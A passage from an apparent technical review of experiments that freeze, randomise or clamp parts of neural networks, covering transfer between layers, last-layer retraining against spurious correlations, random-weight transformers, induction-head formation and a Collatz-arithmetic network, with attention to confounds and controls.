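| From B (same task) | No loss for n = 1 or 2; a loss for 3 to 6, worst at 4 and 5; almost none at 7 | No loss |
| From A (new task) | Almost no loss for n = 1 or 2; slight at 3; larger from 4 on, about 8 points by the last layer | A gain of 1.6 points on average |
| Random weights | Rapid loss for n = 1 and 2; close to chance from 3 on | (not applicable) |

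The same-task control makes it possible to split the loss on a new task in two:

acc(base) − acc(A frozen) = [acc(base) − acc(B frozen)] + [acc(B frozen) − acc(A frozen)]

The first bracket is the drop in performance from cutting a network at layer n and retraining everything above the cut. The second is the drop from using layers that learned a different task. Yosinski and colleagues found that cutting the network caused most of the total drop at layers 3 to 5, and that the change of task caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, they would have attributed the whole drop in the middle layers to those layers being too specialised for task A.

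The second kind of accuracy loss grows as the tasks become less alike. When one half of ImageNet held man-made things and the other natural ones, the loss reached 25 points by the last layer, compared with 8 for the random split. Even then, the copied layers did better than random ones. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the network with three random layers failed to fit even its training images, and Yosinski and colleagues suggest that different settings might have helped it.

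The gain from layers that learned A and then trained on B was unexpected. Longer training can't explain it, because the control networks trained for just as long and showed no such gain. Some effect of learning A therefore persisted through 450,000 further steps on B.

### Co-adaptation

The loss in the same-task control cannot come from knowledge missing from the frozen layers, because those layers came from a network that scored 62.5 per cent. Putting that network's own upper layers back would restore the score exactly, but retraining the upper layers from new random weights did not produce weights that worked as well. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had become co-adapted, meaning that they depended on one another in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone.

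This could happen in the number-reading network. Suppose its encoder outputs two values that match when a number is even and differ when it is odd, and the decoder trained with it has a unit that compares them. A fresh decoder has to learn this comparison from random weights, and it gets little training signal at first because neither value alone predicts the answer. When both parts train together, the encoder can change too, for example by moving towards a single value for evenness that the decoder can learn to use right away.

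This would explain why the drop in performance disappeared when the copied layers were free to train, and why it almost disappeared at layer 7. With seven layers frozen, the new part is one linear layer followed by softmax, which is in effect a linear probe for the network's own classes. Fitting it is a convex problem. When fewer layers are frozen, the new layers have to learn a non-linear function, and training can get stuck in a poor solution.

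Performance may therefore drop after freezing because the frozen part lacks something the task needs, or because it has everything needed in a form that new layers have trouble learning to use. The same-task control measures the second problem, but only for one way of training. Each of these networks took nine and a half days to train on a graphics processor, so the experimenters did few runs per layer and did not search for settings that would help the new layers recover.

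### Freezing part of an encoder

Co-adaptation could also explain a puzzling result in neuroscience. In *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining*, Bae, Richards and colleagues (2025) used recordings of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to train a network to reconstruct the film frames the mouse was watching. They first trained the encoder on types of neuron with statistically regular activity, then fine-tuned it on less regular neurons from other animals, with a new decoder and new random input vectors for the new neurons. The reconstructions scored 0.593 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. A network trained from scratch on all the neurons scored 0.528.

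The experimenters froze parts of the encoder during fine-tuning to find out where it stored what it had learned. Freezing only the early, middle or late layers ruined the reconstructions, but freezing the whole encoder preserved more of the spatial content. They concluded that the knowledge was distributed over the encoder and depended on its parts working together.

The experiment doesn't show where the network stores knowledge. Freezing a layer removes nothing from it, so a network with frozen middle layers starts fine-tuning with all the knowledge it gained in pretraining, wherever that knowledge is. The partly frozen network can also compute anything the fully frozen one can, because its free layers could stay as they are. If it performs worse than the fully frozen network, training must have changed the free layers in a way that hurt performance.

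A mismatch between frozen and moving layers would account for that. The decoder and the input vectors start out random, and the Keras guide warns that large early gradients from random parts can damage trained weights. The encoder's layers stay matched if all of them are frozen, and they can adjust together if all of them are free. If only some are frozen, the others change and no longer match what the frozen layers were trained to work with. "Coordinated interactions" may be another name for this, but layers can depend on one another's exact outputs even if they don't jointly store any particular fact.

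In the study, ordinary fine-tuning changed the encoder's weights by only about 0.18 per cent. That seems too small for the "holistic" adaptation that Bae and colleagues think the encoder needs. It also makes a serious mismatch less likely, unless unfrozen layers change much more when the layers next to them are frozen. But a small change in weights can have a large effect on outputs, so the figure doesn't rule out either explanation.

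The evidence is also thin because it consists of example images, without scores or a frozen random encoder for comparison. A better test of the mismatch explanation would be to train the decoder and the input vectors before unfreezing some of the encoder's layers, as the Keras guide advises. If the reconstructions stayed good, mismatch would be the likely cause of the original failure. To test whether knowledge is distributed, the researcher would have to remove some of it, for example by replacing one layer at a time with random weights.

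### Replacing only the readout

Retraining only the readout mostly avoids this problem, because the fit is convex. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this method to examine networks that had learned a misleading shortcut. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images, so a network can do well in training by recognising water.

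To detect the shortcut, the experimenters divided the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and reported accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, froze everything except the readout, and fitted a new readout to held-out images drawn equally from the four groups, using only about 500 images for Waterbirds. Because the frozen network produced 2,048 values for each image, they used a penalty that drives many of the readout's weights to zero, and they averaged ten fits on different balanced samples.

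The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other datasets. Group DRO, the strongest rival method, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and requires a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Original readout (%) | New readout (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
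| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The encoders had learned much more about birds and hair than the networks' outputs suggested. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues removed every training image with a mismatched background. The resulting network could still recognise birds, although it scored only 38.4 per cent on its worst group. When the same birds were shown against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was about 94 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

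The network's scores suggest why. Its score for a whole image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The original readout gave the background so much weight that it could override the bird, and the new readout changed the weights. The new readout was less accurate on images like those in training, where the background helps. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent.

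When the experimenters instead retrained every layer from random weights on the balanced images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 77.8 per cent on CelebA. The frozen encoder had therefore supplied something the network could not learn from the balanced images alone.

It is less clear where the encoder learned this. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. An ImageNet encoder never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7 per cent with a new readout, about 4 points below the fine-tuned one. An encoder trained on Waterbirds alone reached 53.9 per cent. Most of the knowledge about birds therefore seems to predate the misleading data. CelebA provides better evidence of learning despite a shortcut, since an encoder trained on it from random weights reached 85.0 per cent, compared with 73.1 for an ImageNet encoder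 not trained on it.

A control experiment with small networks shows how well an encoder can support a task it was not trained on. Each image had a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a 7 or a 9 in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom digit, but the top digit always agreed with the label in training. The network relied on the top digit alone, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. A new readout raised this to 99 per cent. But a network trained only on the top digits reached 92.5 per cent with a new readout for the bottom ones, so most of the success evidently came from general features for recognising digits. When the bottom half showed clothes or vehicles, the network trained on both halves did about as well as this control. It beat the control on all three kinds of picture when the two halves disagreed in as few as 1 per cent of the training images.

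The choice of images for fitting the readout also matters. Fitting it to a balanced sample of the encoder's own training images gave 80.7 per cent on CelebA, against 88.3 with held-out images. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder representing the few rare-group images it trained on differently from new images of the same kind. When they left the rarest group out of the encoder's training and used those images only to fit the readout, the score rose to 89.0, even though the encoder had trained on less data. A fresh-decoder test that reuses the encoder's training data could similarly understate how useful the encoder's representations are.

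### Later work on retraining the readout

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues compared encoders from different training methods by giving each one a new readout (*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2022). On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8 per cent on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6. With new readouts on both encoders, the scores were 91.1 and 90. Across six datasets, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2 points. These methods had mainly changed how the readout weighted the features and hardly improved the features themselves. The choice of pretraining affected the encoder much more.

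Some studies had reported gains even when the new readout was fitted to data as unbalanced as the original training set, which suggested that refitting itself helped. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no gain when the new data had the same balance of groups as the old, and large gains when the balance was better. They had first suspected that ordinary training biased the readout by squeezing each class's representations together, but their measurements did not support this.

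This makes the original readout look less like a failure of training. It relied on the background because the background predicted the labels. A new readout can reveal a feature only if that feature helps predict the labels in the new readout's own training data. If a researcher had fitted a new readout to more Waterbirds images of the usual kind, it would also have relied on the background, and the test would have missed the bird features the encoder had learned.

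The frozen encoder also limits what a new readout can do. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and it classified them by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Fitting a new readout to images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 per cent. The original encoder may hold too little information about shape, or hold it in a form that a linear readout cannot extract.

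### Training on both sides of a frozen component

In all these experiments, the new layers sat on top of the frozen ones. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, also trained the layer below, which changes what the score means. They tested whether language models learn semantic roles, or who did what to whom, from predicting the next word alone. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text, ranging from 0.4 million to 57 million weights, not counting the input vectors. Each model then received a question such as "Who took a walk?", followed by a sentence, and had to mark where the answer began and ended. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

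In the main test, which the paper calls a frozen linear probe, the transformer layers stayed fixed while a small readout was trained to find the start and end of the answer. The token embeddings, a table with one input vector for each word or piece of a word, were also trained. In the largest model, the readout has 1,536 weights and the table has about 23 million. In the smallest model, the table has roughly ten times as many weights as all the frozen layers together.

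The experimenters left the embeddings trainable because a special marker separated the question from the sentence, and the models had never been trained with the marker in that role. A model with fixed embeddings might have failed only because the format was unfamiliar. But gradients pass back through frozen layers, so the embeddings could also adapt to the new task. The score therefore measures how well the task can be learned when the embeddings and the readout both adjust to the frozen layers between them, rather than what a linear classifier can read from the original representations.

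The random baseline has random middle layers, but its embeddings and readout are trained in the same way as the frozen model's, so it shows what the trainable parts can achieve without pretrained layers. In the largest model, the baseline scored 26.1, the "frozen probe" 44.7 and full fine-tuning 65.8. Trainable embeddings alone therefore can't explain the frozen model's score. However, the baseline's embeddings presumably start from random values, so some of the 18.6-point gap between the baseline and the frozen probe may come from pretrained word vectors, as with the geography probes on Pythia.

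In a stricter version, Griffiths and Musolesi froze every embedding except the one for the marker. The gap between pretrained and random layers shrank to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest. In the two smallest models, it was indistinguishable from zero. The scores for the largest model show what happened:

| Layers in the middle | Embeddings frozen | Embeddings trained |
|---|---|---|
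| Random | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained | 31.6 | 44.7 |

Training the embeddings added 13.1 points with pretrained layers and nothing with random ones, so most of the original gap depended on having both pretrained layers and trainable embeddings. Perhaps the pretrained layers could already work out roles but needed the question in a more familiar form. Or perhaps they had learned general ways of combining words, and training the embeddings put these to a new use. As Griffiths and Musolesi point out, "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" have the same embeddings, so the frozen layers must tell them apart. But this doesn't show that those layers distinguished the roles before the embeddings changed.

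The choice between the two versions also affects the paper's headline measure, the share of the improvement over random layers that the model achieves without full fine-tuning:

share = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random)

With trained embeddings, the share is 0.47 for the largest model. With frozen embeddings, the same formula gives about 0.10.

The experimenters also fitted linear probes to each layer before any training on the question task, so these probes measure the original representations. The probes scored between 10 and 26. Those on the embeddings scored about 10 points lower than those on the layers above, so the layers above made the answers easier to extract. But random layers can do that too, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits, and these probes were not compared with probes on a random network. The best evidence that pretraining taught the layers something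 about roles is therefore the gap of about 3 points in the two larger models, and even that may be partly due to the pretrained word vectors.

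## What does freezing an untrained component show?

Freezing a component at its random starting weights tests whether a network can learn a task without training that component. Even if the network can, it may still need the component, because random weights also transform and mix information.

To measure the effect of freezing a component C, the researcher also trains a second network in full and compares the two:

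cost of freezing C = score(everything trained) − score(C frozen)

If a network trained with component C frozen at its random initial weights performs about as well as one trained in full, the other components could learn the task without C being trained. A large drop in performance shows only that they did not do so with these random weights and training settings.

A network can perform well with an untrained component frozen and still depend on that component. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers. Each had an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. One version reached 100 per cent accuracy with its attention frozen at random weights, and Smithline and Mascioli concluded that its feed-forward layer can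 solve the task independently. But adding 7 to 395 means carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens and on to the hundreds, and information about the other digits could reach the feed-forward layer at each position only through the random attention. When Smithline and Mascioli trained the same design in full and then set the attention's output to zero, accuracy fell to 17 per cent.

### Learning around random weights

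Transformer layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it. A random layer therefore doesn't wipe out what earlier layers computed, and later layers can learn to ignore what it adds. A wide random layer can also help, because it supplies many arbitrary functions of its input for later layers to combine.

For example, no linear classifier can tell whether a two-digit number in base 7 is even if it receives only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0). Now pass these two values through a layer of units that each compute max(0, ax₁ + bx₂ + c), with a, b and c drawn at random. If one unit happens to have the weights 1, 1 and −1, it outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other patterns. A readout that also receives x₁ and x₂ can then compute

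x₁ + x₂ − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. No unit needs exactly these weights. Each unit produces a list of four outputs, one per pattern, and with enough different lists, some weighted sum of them will match any four targets. Training only has to find that sum.

Longer numbers require a much wider random layer. Ten digits have 1,024 patterns of odd and even, so a random layer needs about a thousand units to be able to match any set of labels. A trainable layer in front of the random one can greatly reduce the number of units needed. It could learn to pass on only how many of the ten digits are odd, which has eleven possible values, and a few dozen random units would probably be enough to tell odd counts from even ones. What a network can learn with a random layer therefore depends on that layer's width and on which of the neighbouring layers can train.

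### Random components in translation networks

Researchers had long fitted readouts to random recurrent networks, an approach called reservoir computing. *Reservoir Transformers* (2020) extended this approach to transformers by placing frozen random layers between trained ones, which sometimes improved performance. In *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020), Bogoychev used frozen random weights to compare a transformer's embeddings, attention and feed-forward layers.

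The main network had 213 million weights and translated from Turkish to English. BLEU, the score for its translations, measures their overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Bogoychev repeated the experiment with a smaller translation network and with a language model. The score for the language model was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, so lower is better.

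| Trained components | Large translator (BLEU) | Smaller translator (BLEU) | Language model (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.3 | 23.9 | 37.4 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 22.6 | 22.3 | 118.4 |
| Embeddings and feed-forward | 22.3 | 20.5 | 47.5 |
| Embeddings and attention | 23.2 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| Attention only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 209.3 |
| Feed-forward only | 20.8 | 17.5 | 157.3 |
| Embeddings only | 4.4 | 3.9 | 131.7 |

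Freezing any one component of the large translation model lowered its score by at most 2 points, but freezing both attention and the feed-forward layers ruined its translations. Bogoychev concluded that these two components serve the same function and that either can mostly replace the other.

Changing the sizes of the two components gave some support to this. When the queries and keys in attention were cut to an eighth of their size, freezing attention worsened performance by 1.3 points and freezing the feed-forward layers worsened it by 3.0. When the feed-forward layers were a quarter as wide, freezing attention worsened performance by 3.1 points and freezing the feed-forward layers by 0.2. Freezing a component did little harm when the other one was large enough to make up for it.

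Attention and feed-forward layers can't do the same job, because a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Frozen attention still moves information between positions, even though its weights are random. Bogoychev tested how much the random weights contribute by replacing them with identity matrices, which pass vectors on unchanged. BLEU fell from 22.3 to 19.4 when the frozen attention had identity weights, but only from 23.2 to 22.9 when the frozen feed-forward layers did. The trained components apparently benefited from the random attention but very little from the random feed-forward layers. However, identity weights aren't a neutral baseline for attention, because they make each head concentrate on a single word.

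Freezing the language model's embeddings tripled its perplexity, and Bogoychev inferred that language modelling is learned in the embeddings. This inference is uncertain because the output layer shared its weights with the embeddings and so was frozen too. The damage may have come from the random output layer instead. The translation models shared weights in the same way and their performance fell much less, but it was measured with BLEU, which depends only on the words a model outputs, while perplexity depends on the exact probability it assigns to each word.

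### Random attention

Bogoychev froze all the attention matrices together. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, separated the weights that decide where a position looks from those that decide what it copies. In each attention head, position i computes a query q_i = W_Q h_i, and every position j that it can look at offers a key k_j = W_K h_j. The output at position i is

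Σ_j α_ij W_V h_j, where α_ij = softmax_j(q_i·k_j / √n)

and n is the number of entries in a query. The attention scores α_ij are large where the query and key match.

Dong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with three variants. Frozen-QK keeps W_Q and W_K at their random starting values. Its attention scores still depend on the words, because the vectors h come from trained embeddings and layers. Frozen-MLP keeps the feed-forward layers random. MixiT replaces the attention scores with a random matrix drawn once and trains everything else. Position 9, for example, always takes the same proportions from the same positions, whatever words they hold.

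The tasks included retrieval, in which the network reads up to 30 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one symbol. In the k-hop task, it must follow a chain of such look-ups. In the memorisation task, it must learn random answers to 512² questions. A dash marks combinations for which Dong and colleagues gave no result.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
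| Retrieval (%) | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| k-hop (%) | 99.99 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Ten-digit addition (%) | 98.6 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses (%) | 95.8 | – | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Sentiment of reviews (%) | 90.6 | – | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Memorisation (%) | 100 | 19 | 69 | 67 |
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (log perplexity) | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

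The comparison between Frozen-QK and MixiT is the most informative. Neither has trained query or key weights, but only Frozen-QK has an attention pattern that depends on the input, and only Frozen-QK can retrieve. Retrieval therefore seems to need input-dependent attention, but not trained queries and keys. MixiT also drops the softmax and encodes positions differently, so those changes may contribute to the difference.

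MixiT did slightly better than the standard network on sentiment. A review's sentiment depends largely on which words it contains, as the word-count baselines for probes also showed, so a fixed mixture of positions loses little.

Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive on language modelling, but freezing the queries and keys raised perplexity from about 21 to 24 on web text and from about 16 to 22 on Wikipedia, so training them still helped. They also proved that a single layer with random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier positions, provided the inputs are bounded. The proof treats each random head as a random feature, like the random units in the evenness example. It shows that suitable weights exist for the trained parts, but not how many heads are needed or whether training will find those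 weights.

Dong and colleagues concluded from these results that attention handles reasoning about the context, while the feed-forward layers do most of the memorising with some help from attention. The conclusion about memorising is based on a single task, in which freezing the feed-forward layers removed half the trainable weights, compared with 8 per cent for the queries and keys. They therefore also reported the bits stored per trainable weight, which were 2.98 for the standard network, 2.25 for Frozen-QK and 1.13 for Frozen-MLP. At the standard network's rate, a fully trained network with as few trainable weights as Frozen-MLP would have memorised about 50 per cent of the answers. Frozen-MLP memorised 19 per cent, so the number of weights doesn't explain the whole loss. The standard network memorised all the answers, so its true capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per weight.

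The claim about context is weaker than it sounds. The Frozen-MLP model retrieved perfectly, which shows that retrieval doesn't require trained feed-forward layers. But the model still had its random feed-forward layers, and the trained attention may have used them.

### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) used two-layer networks and froze every layer between the embeddings and the readout. For ten-digit addition, they trained about 104,000 of the 25 million weights.

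| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 (%) | Random layers, width 16 (%) | All trained, width 1,024 (%) | All trained, width 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100 | 1.3 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Retrieval | 100 | 7.5 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 26.6 | 100 | 67.5 |
| Balanced parentheses | 100 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100 |

Width mattered much more for the random networks. For addition modulo 199, a width of 16 was nearly enough for a trained network, but a random network of that width learned almost nothing.

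Zhong and Andreas concluded that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training and that training only has to find an encoding of the inputs and outputs that brings them out. But the trained embeddings contribute a lot. When the researchers trained only the readout, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to a random network, test accuracy was 0.4 per cent on modular addition and 17.7 per cent on retrieval. When they also trained the embeddings, the numbers in the modular task lay on circles in embedding space, as they do in fully trained networks, and this arrangement is a good part of the solution. However, an embedding table handles each number separately, so only the random layers could combine two numbers into information about their sum.

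Zhong and Andreas's explanation is subspace selection. The trained embeddings steer the computation into a few directions of a wide space, where the random layers happen to do roughly what the task requires. To test this, they trained the embeddings and readout of a width-512 random transformer to imitate small transformers of various widths. The random transformer imitated those of width 12 fairly well, but its error rose sharply at widths 16 and 32.

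Random networks should therefore do badly on tasks that need more capacity, and they did. In a memorisation task, a fully trained network learned 80.5 per cent of the answers and a random one learned 4.5 per cent. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 with about 10 million trainable weights did only about as well as a fully trained one of width 32 with 0.7 million.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a one-layer transformer compute a kernel estimator even when all its weights are random and untrained. A kernel estimator predicts the value for a new case by averaging the values of known examples, counting more similar examples more heavily.

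### Fixing activations instead of weights

A frozen random component adds an unknown transformation that the rest of the network has to compensate for. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by fixing a component's activations (its outputs) instead of its weights. In this method, which they call clamping, they overwrote chosen activations at every training step with the values that a perfect component would produce, and trained the rest of the network using gradients.

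An **induction head** is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. Given the sequence A 0 B 1 A, it predicts 0. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that adds a copy of each item to the next position, so the position holding 0 also records A. At the final A, the induction head attends to the position that records A and copies the 0 there to the output.

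Singh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sequences like this one, made of handwritten characters and labels. They assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the network could not memorise them. In ordinary training, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time, because the network was guessing between the two labels in the sequence. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

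A toy model suggests why learning stalls and then speeds up. Suppose three parts a, b and c affect the output only through their product:

L = ½ Σ_ijk (a\*_i b\*_j c\*_k − a_i b_j c_k)²

The gradient for a contains the factor b_j c_k, so a hardly changes while b and c are close to zero. The same holds for b and c, so all three change slowly until they are large enough to speed each other up. But a improves smoothly from the first step if b and c are frozen at their correct values, b* and c*.

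The experimenters then looked for parts of the real circuit that behave like a, b and c.

| Clamped to perfect values | Left to learn | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop in loss over about 200,000 iterations |
| Where one first-layer head looks | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
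| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth from the start |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

This points to three subcircuits: one copies the previous item in the first layer, one matches the query to that copy, and one copies the label to the output. Each forms quickly if the other two already work. In ordinary training, each slows the others at first and then all three improve together, so they don't form in a strict sequence. Singh and colleagues also applied perfect attention patterns to checkpoints from an ordinary run. Label copying was ahead of the rest of the circuit, but every curve still dropped suddenly, so the checkpoints alone would not have shown that label copying can develop smoothly.

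How long each subcircuit takes to learn depends on the data. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed only copying. Earlier work had focused on matching and assumed copying was easy.

Singh and colleagues also tried freezing weights, and their result is a warning for freezing experiments in general. They trained three networks from different random starts, and all three developed a working first layer. They then froze each first layer in turn and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster if it had the same random start as the network that supplied the first layer. All three first layers held the necessary information, but they stored it along different directions, and a second layer with a different start took longer to learn to use them. Clamping can also affect the result. The clamp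 on the first layer kept the copied item separate from the original, which made the remaining task a little easier.

### Confounds and controls

A frozen network has fewer trainable weights, so it may do worse only because it is in effect smaller. The control is a fully trained network with the same number of trainable weights. Bogoychev's results include a rough version of this control. With its feed-forward layers frozen, the large translator had 111 million trainable weights and a BLEU score of 23.2. A network with much narrower feed-forward layers also scored 23.2, with all of its 137 million weights trained. Freezing the layers therefore seems to have lowered the score about as much as narrowing them would have.

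Smithline and Mascioli separated the effects of size and training more carefully. Some of their networks split the feed-forward layer into four smaller experts, with a router that sends each position to one of them. These networks relied more on attention. With the feed-forward output set to zero, they still got 44 per cent of digits right, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary networks. Networks with an unsplit layer as narrow as one expert got 24 per cent, so the narrower layer accounted for part of the difference. Networks with the router frozen at random weights got 49 per cent. The difference from 44 per cent was within the variation between runs, so the greater reliance on attention evidently did not come from what the router learned.

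**Training settings** chosen for full training may not suit a network with a frozen component, whose gradients can be larger or smaller. Dong and colleagues searched for the best settings for each design on most tasks. Zhong and Andreas used one learning rate for all the transformers on their algorithmic tasks. On the parentheses task, their fully trained network of width 1,024 scored 92.3 per cent and the random one scored 100, which they attributed to imperfect settings for the fully trained network. A shared learning rate can therefore also make freezing look better than it is. Networks with frozen components may also need longer training. Bogoychev's large translator took 19 passes through the data when fully trained and up to 37 with two components frozen. Stopping every run after 19 passes would have exaggerated how much freezing hurts performance, and Bogoychev avoided this by training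 each network until it stopped improving.

The **scale of the random weights** matters because a frozen component can't correct a bad starting scale through training. Dong and colleagues found that a network with only its embeddings and readout trained solved ten-digit addition with two layers but scored 24 per cent with eight. With more random layers, the representations of different words become more alike, until the readout can't tell them apart. MixiT, whose random matrices are scaled to prevent this, scored 100 per cent with sixteen layers. MixiT's feed-forward layers were also trained, so scale may not be the only reason for its higher score. A direct control would repeat the frozen run at several scales, with several random draws at each.

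**Other components may take over** the work that the frozen one would have done. In that case, a small drop in performance shows only that the network has another way to learn the task. When the feed-forward layers in Bogoychev's translation models were trainable, freezing all the attention lowered the score by 2 points. With those layers frozen, freezing only the attention from the output sentence to the source sentence lowered it by 13. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the eight heads in their network's second layer throughout training, the remaining head learned the task, whichever one it was, although more slowly.

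The control is to freeze the likely substitutes as well, alone and in combination. Examining how the frozen network solves the task also helps, because equally accurate networks can use different methods. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, trained a small transformer to count how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. They froze some of its weights at zero, so that attention could use only the symbols' positions or only their identities. Both versions were more than 99.8 per cent accurate. Attention in the position-only version spread almost evenly over all the symbols and the later layers did the counting, while attention in the identity-only version picked out matching symbols. When they unfroze the weights and trained further, each network kept its method.

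Sometimes the trained components cannot make up for the frozen one. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves this for a shallow transformer and a family of simple formal languages, where the task is to decide whether a string of any length belongs to a given language. The network cannot learn the whole family if only the attention or only the output layer is trained. It can learn the whole family if the output layer is trained for one step, then the attention for one step, and then the output layer until it converges.

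## What happened when both tests were run on one network?

Gomezjurado Gonzalez applied both probing and freezing to her number-reading Collatz network. In the first version of her paper, from spring 2026, she concluded that the encoder learned the necessary arithmetic early and that the decoder then took a long time to learn to use it. The revised version of October 2026 added baselines and a new freezing experiment, which contradicted that conclusion. A fresh decoder given the encoder from early in training did little better than one given a random encoder.

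### One Collatz step, digit by digit

For an odd number n, the network has to output 3n + 1. A person doing this by hand would work from right to left, multiplying each digit by 3 and adding the carry, with an extra 1 added at the rightmost digit. The table shows these steps for 173, which is 255 in base 8.

| Digit of n | 3 × digit + carry | Digit written | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (last) | 15 + 1 = 16 | 0 | 2 |
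| 5 (middle) | 15 + 2 = 17 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (first) | 6 + 2 = 8 | 0 | 1 |

The final carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 1010. Changing the last digit of the input can change every digit of the answer. If the input is 251 instead of 255, the carries are smaller and the answer is 774. The network outputs the leading digit first, so it has to account for the carries before it has produced any of the digits they come from.

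Halving an even number is easier. In base 8, each digit of the answer depends on only two digits of the input:

e_i = ⌊d_i / 2⌋ + 4 · (d_{i+1} mod 2)

Here d_i is the input digit at the same place, d_{i+1} is the digit to its left, and the brackets mean rounding down. No carry moves more than one place. For 252, the output digits are 1, 2 + 0 and 1 + 4, so the answer is 125.

The network's mistakes reflect this difference. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained a network without any odd numbers whose carries run for more than two steps. It got 99.9 per cent of even numbers right but only 38.3 per cent of odd ones. Telling even from odd is therefore a small part of the task, and most of the difficulty is in the carries.

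### The first conclusion

At step 2,000 of training, a linear probe on the encoder's output told even from odd numbers with 99.7 per cent accuracy, but the whole network got only about 38 per cent of held-out numbers right. The encoder could still have lacked something the task needs, or it could have had everything while the decoder was not yet able to use it.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez used three freezing experiments to decide between them. In the first, she froze the encoder of a finished network and trained a fresh decoder on it. This network reached 70 per cent accuracy at step 24,000, compared with step 66,000 for a network trained from scratch. In the second, which she called a rewind, she kept the finished encoder frozen, reset the decoder to its state at step 2,000 and trained it again. Accuracy reached 97.6 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for a network whose encoder and decoder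 trained together. In the third, she froze a finished decoder and trained a fresh encoder below it, and accuracy stalled or fell.

Probing detected knowledge in the encoder at step 2,000, and a decoder learned quickly when given the finished encoder, so the decoder seemed to be causing the long delay before the network generalised. The June 2026 version advised that further training of the encoder is wasted once probes for properties such as evenness reach their maximum. Following that advice would have meant stopping this encoder's training after a few thousand steps.

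The third experiment is weak evidence for this account because co-adaptation could explain the failure. Even if the frozen decoder is excellent, a fresh encoder may not reproduce the layout that the decoder was trained to read. The failure therefore doesn't show that the encoder is the part with the reusable knowledge.

### Erasing evenness

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested whether the decoder used the evenness that the probe had found. The weights w of the probe define a direction in the representation space, u = w/‖w‖. She removed the part of each encoder vector that lay along this direction before passing it to the decoder:

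h′ = h − (h·u)u

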